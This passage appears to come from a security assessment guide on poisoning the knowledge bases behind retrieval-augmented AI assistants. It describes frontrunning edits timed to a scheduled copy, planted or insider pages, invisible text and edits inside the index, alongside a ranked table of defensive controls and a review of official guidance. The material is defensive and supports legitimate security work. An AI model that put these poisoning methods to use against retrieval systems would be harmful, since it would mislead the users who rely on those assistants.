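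A second round can test timing. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, describes "frontrunning", in which an attacker edits a public site shortly before a scheduled copy. In the invented deployment, someone could change a wiki page at 09:58 and restore it at 10:02. The ingester would copy the false version at 10:00, and the assistant could use it for about an hour while the wiki itself looked correct. If the page were on a website that the crawler visits once a week, the false version would stay in use for a week.

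For large public datasets, the NSA guidance recommends randomising the order of copying, or freezing edits long enough for someone to review them. An operator who can't freeze a supplier's site could fetch each page twice, a few hours apart, and admit only text that appears both times. An attacker would then have to keep a false version online for longer, giving the site's owner more time to notice it.

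### The gaps, and the evidence for them

No published survey appears to measure how many companies have these controls, so there is no sound basis for saying that most companies lack them. OWASP (2026) reports over 10,000 downloads of its latest list of risks within 48 hours, which suggests interest in the list but doesn't show how many companies act on it. UpGuard's scan comes closer to measuring practice. It found that 35% of the Chroma databases it reached returned data without a login, but it covered only one product and only servers visible on the internet. The evidence for the other gaps comes from individual cases, product documentation and the guidance itself.

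**Connectors with loose permissions.** Ask Astro is an assistant that answers questions about Apache Airflow, a program for scheduling data jobs. *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024), a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that the assistant ingested official documentation, GitHub issues, Stack Overflow threads and user-submitted code. It downloaded this material over an encrypted connection, which prevents tampering in transit but does not limit who can write an issue or a forum answer. This is a single case, but Slack AI, ConfusedPilot and EchoLeak show the same problem in widely used products.

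A deployment can control who reads its documents without controlling who adds them. OWASP's 2025 entry on vector and embedding weaknesses recommends dividing the database so that one group of users can't see another group's data. It also recommends logs that nobody can alter, but only of retrieval. A company could follow both recommendations and still have no record of who added a document, so the assessor should ask for the write log separately.

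Wanger's May 2026 survey of seven vector stores found that none signs records of where its contents came from, looks for unusual patterns during ingestion, or checks stored embeddings. An operator who relies on the database alone therefore has none of these controls. The survey covers only built-in features, so it doesn't show how many operators have added their own. It relies on vendors' documentation, and vendors may have added features since. Wanger also has an interest in the result because he proposes a remedy.

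The survey's results on access controls are better. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, warned that vector stores may lack strong access controls, encryption of stored data and audit logs. Wanger lists all five dedicated databases as having access controls, but a plain "yes" doesn't show how they differ. Chroma, for example, cannot confine a user to one collection. Audit logs vary more. Pinecone and Weaviate have them, Qdrant and Milvus have them but leave them off by default, and Chroma has none.

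Old material is likely to have the weakest records, because a new ingestion program documents only what it processes. The NSA guidance suggests using reference data and trusted third parties to fill in missing metadata. The assessor should check that staff have labelled metadata filled in this way as reconstructed.

**Missing reconciliation and untested removal.** By default, Azure AI Search does not detect deleted files. Tests of removal seem even rarer than reconciliation. One team recommends tombstones for deleted documents but did not test restoring a backup with them. Without such tests, a company may not know whether even a well-designed deletion procedure works until an incident occurs.

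### Few studies of the supply itself

Research has concentrated on other parts of the problem. Of the 135 works in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 64 are mainly about attacks, 56 about defences and 15 about evaluation. The overall numbers of attacks and defences are similar, but they concern different stages:

| Stage | Works mainly on attacks | Works mainly on defences |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the knowledge base | 42 | 4 |
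| Search | 5 | 12 |
| Use of the retrieved text | 1 | 21 |
| Confidentiality | 16 | 19 |

Of the four defences for the knowledge base, D-RAG and *Proof-Carrying Answers* cover provenance, while RAGForensics and RAGOrigin cover tracing. None is mainly about batch monitoring, reconciliation or reliable deletion.

The ratio of 42 to 4 probably overstates the imbalance. Each work counts only once, under its main subject, so RAGShield appears among the defences that act after retrieval, even though its first version rejects unsigned documents at ingestion. The search found 552 eligible works, from which experts chose 132 before adding three more. The search ended on 30 April 2026, six days before Wanger published VectorPin. Even if there were really three times as many defences, attacks on the knowledge base would outnumber them by more than three to one.

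Of the 64 attack papers in the survey, 31 aim at questions the attacker can't know in advance or at extracting unknown records. Only two of the 56 defences address such broad targets, and both mainly concern confidentiality. Probe queries have the same limitation, because they can detect false answers only to questions on the list. Some of the drill's products should therefore have no probe query.

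### What official guidance asks for

OWASP (2026) published the current *Top 10 for LLM Applications* on 3 August 2026. Vector and embedding weaknesses moved from eighth place to ninth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Planted documents can also play a part in prompt injection, ranked first, and data and model poisoning, ranked fifth, so the move to ninth does not mean they have become a minor risk. Assessors can find more detail in the data security guide that OWASP (2026) published in March and its twelve-part implementation playbook.

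Three of the other documents come from US bodies. MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The standards institute NIST has proposed "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. RAND's page on provenance is part of a longer guide to safeguards.

| Document | Status | Relevant content | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
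| OWASP's 2025 entry | Advice | Access control, trusted sources, validation, audits, retrieval logs | Who may write, and how often to audit |
| RAND's provenance page | Advice | Hashes, signatures, metadata checks, scores for sources | Thresholds and a procedure |
| NSA guidance | Advice | A signed log that allows only additions, checks before ingestion, signed revisions | How to apply this to chunks, embeddings and search results |
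| MITRE ATLAS | Catalogue | Techniques that include poisoning a retrieval index | How to judge a particular deployment |
| NIST's overlays | Proposed advice | Controls selected for types of AI system | The operator should check which overlays are final |
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Law for high-risk systems | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The specific controls |

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages organisations to review the joint guidance. A contract or a regulator can make such advice binding, so the assessor should ask whether either does. An internal policy that cites the guidance does not show that anyone follows it.

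The joint guidance is the most specific of the advisory documents. It recommends that whoever revises a piece of data should sign the revision, which would help to trace an edit to an approved manual. However, its authors wrote mostly about training data, and some of the advice works badly for retrieval:

- They treat slow changes in a system's performance as probable drift and abrupt ones as a probable attack. A planted page can change one answer overnight while average accuracy hardly moves, and a patient attacker can add pages over months.
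- They recommend not storing suspicious data. An operator needs to keep a copy outside the index as evidence.
- For crawled websites, they suggest trusting a claim that appears on many sites. In a company's knowledge base, one attacker can send several tickets that agree with each other.
- They recommend discarding a download whose hash has changed. This suits a fixed manual, but a supplier's status page changes legitimately all the time.

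RAND's suggested signals for scoring a document include topical match and contextual fit. Attackers write planted texts to match the topic, so these signals could favour the attack. Institutional affiliation is more useful against outsiders, but an insider's false page also has the right affiliation.

Only Article 15 is law, and it applies to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as certain systems for recruitment, credit scoring or decisions about public benefits. High-risk systems must be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, they also need measures against manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

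Article 15 does not mention retrieval indexes. A planted document arguably falls under the general duty or counts as a manipulative input, but it does not fit easily under training data. An employee who abuses valid publishing rights is harder to describe as an unauthorised third party. A provider of a high-risk system would be wise to protect the index against both, since a court or regulator may read the duty broadly. Article 15 probably doesn't apply to the invented help desk, because it answers questions about returns and supplier products. Contract or consumer law may still decide whether the company has to honour a false return limit.

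### What to do first

The ranking below weighs the effort each control takes against the attacks it stops. The effort estimates are rough and assume a system like the invented help desk. A small team means two or three people who also have other work, and a large team has its own security staff.

| Control | Effort | What it stops or limits | Small team | Large team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login, private network and read-only search credential | Hours | Direct writes by people without rights | 1 | 1 |
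| Fewer sources that outsiders can write to | Hours | Outsiders and forgers on those routes | 2 | 8 |
| Second person for important pages | 5 minutes per change | Insiders and false edits | 3 | 2 |
| Provenance records and answer logs | Days | Time needed to trace and remove any attack | 4 | 3 |
| Probe queries for sensitive questions | Half a day, then minutes per run | Time that a false answer to a listed question survives | 5 | 5 |
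| Removal and restore test | A day | Return of deleted text | 6 | 6 |
| Automatic document checks | Weeks, then hours of review a day | Hidden text, commands and contradictory figures | 7 | 4 |
| Reconciliation | Weeks | Edits inside the index, and leftovers | 8 | 7 |
| Batch baselines | Weeks, then regular tuning | Groups of planted pages | 9 | 9 |
| Signed embeddings | Weeks | Changes to stored embeddings | 10 | 10 |

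Closing the database to direct writes comes first for both teams because it takes only hours and those writes bypass every check in the pipeline. Review by a second person ranks high because it is one of the few controls that stop an insider with a valid key, which signed records do not. A small team can limit this review to the pages used to answer its sensitive questions. If five of those pages change in a day, reviewing them takes 25 minutes.

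Apart from dropping sources, automatic checks account for the largest difference between the two columns. They catch attacks that no reviewer would see, such as invisible text, but they also produce a daily queue of flagged documents. A small team that can't keep up with the queue will soon approve documents unread. A large company has the staff to review the flagged documents, and it would find it harder to drop its tickets and supplier pages as sources.

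Batch baselines rank low because they need regular tuning, catch little when an attacker plants only one page, and have performed well only in limited tests. Signed embeddings come last because they protect against someone who can already write to the database.

Other rankings differ from this one. The prioritised list in *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Ward and Harguess, 2025) includes adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist attacks by training it on examples of them. A company that rents its model usually can't do this, and training would not remove a false page from the index. TechTarget's advice is closer to the order here, since it recommends restricting access to the ingestion programs, watching for unauthorised changes, and protecting backups and replicas as well as the main database.

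Dropping sources ranks second for a small team because it leaves every other control with less to cover. The NSA guidance supports this choice for training data, advising organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled datasets not to use them for now. If only two people ran the invented help desk, they could start with the policy repository alone and add the wiki once they had time to review its flagged pages.
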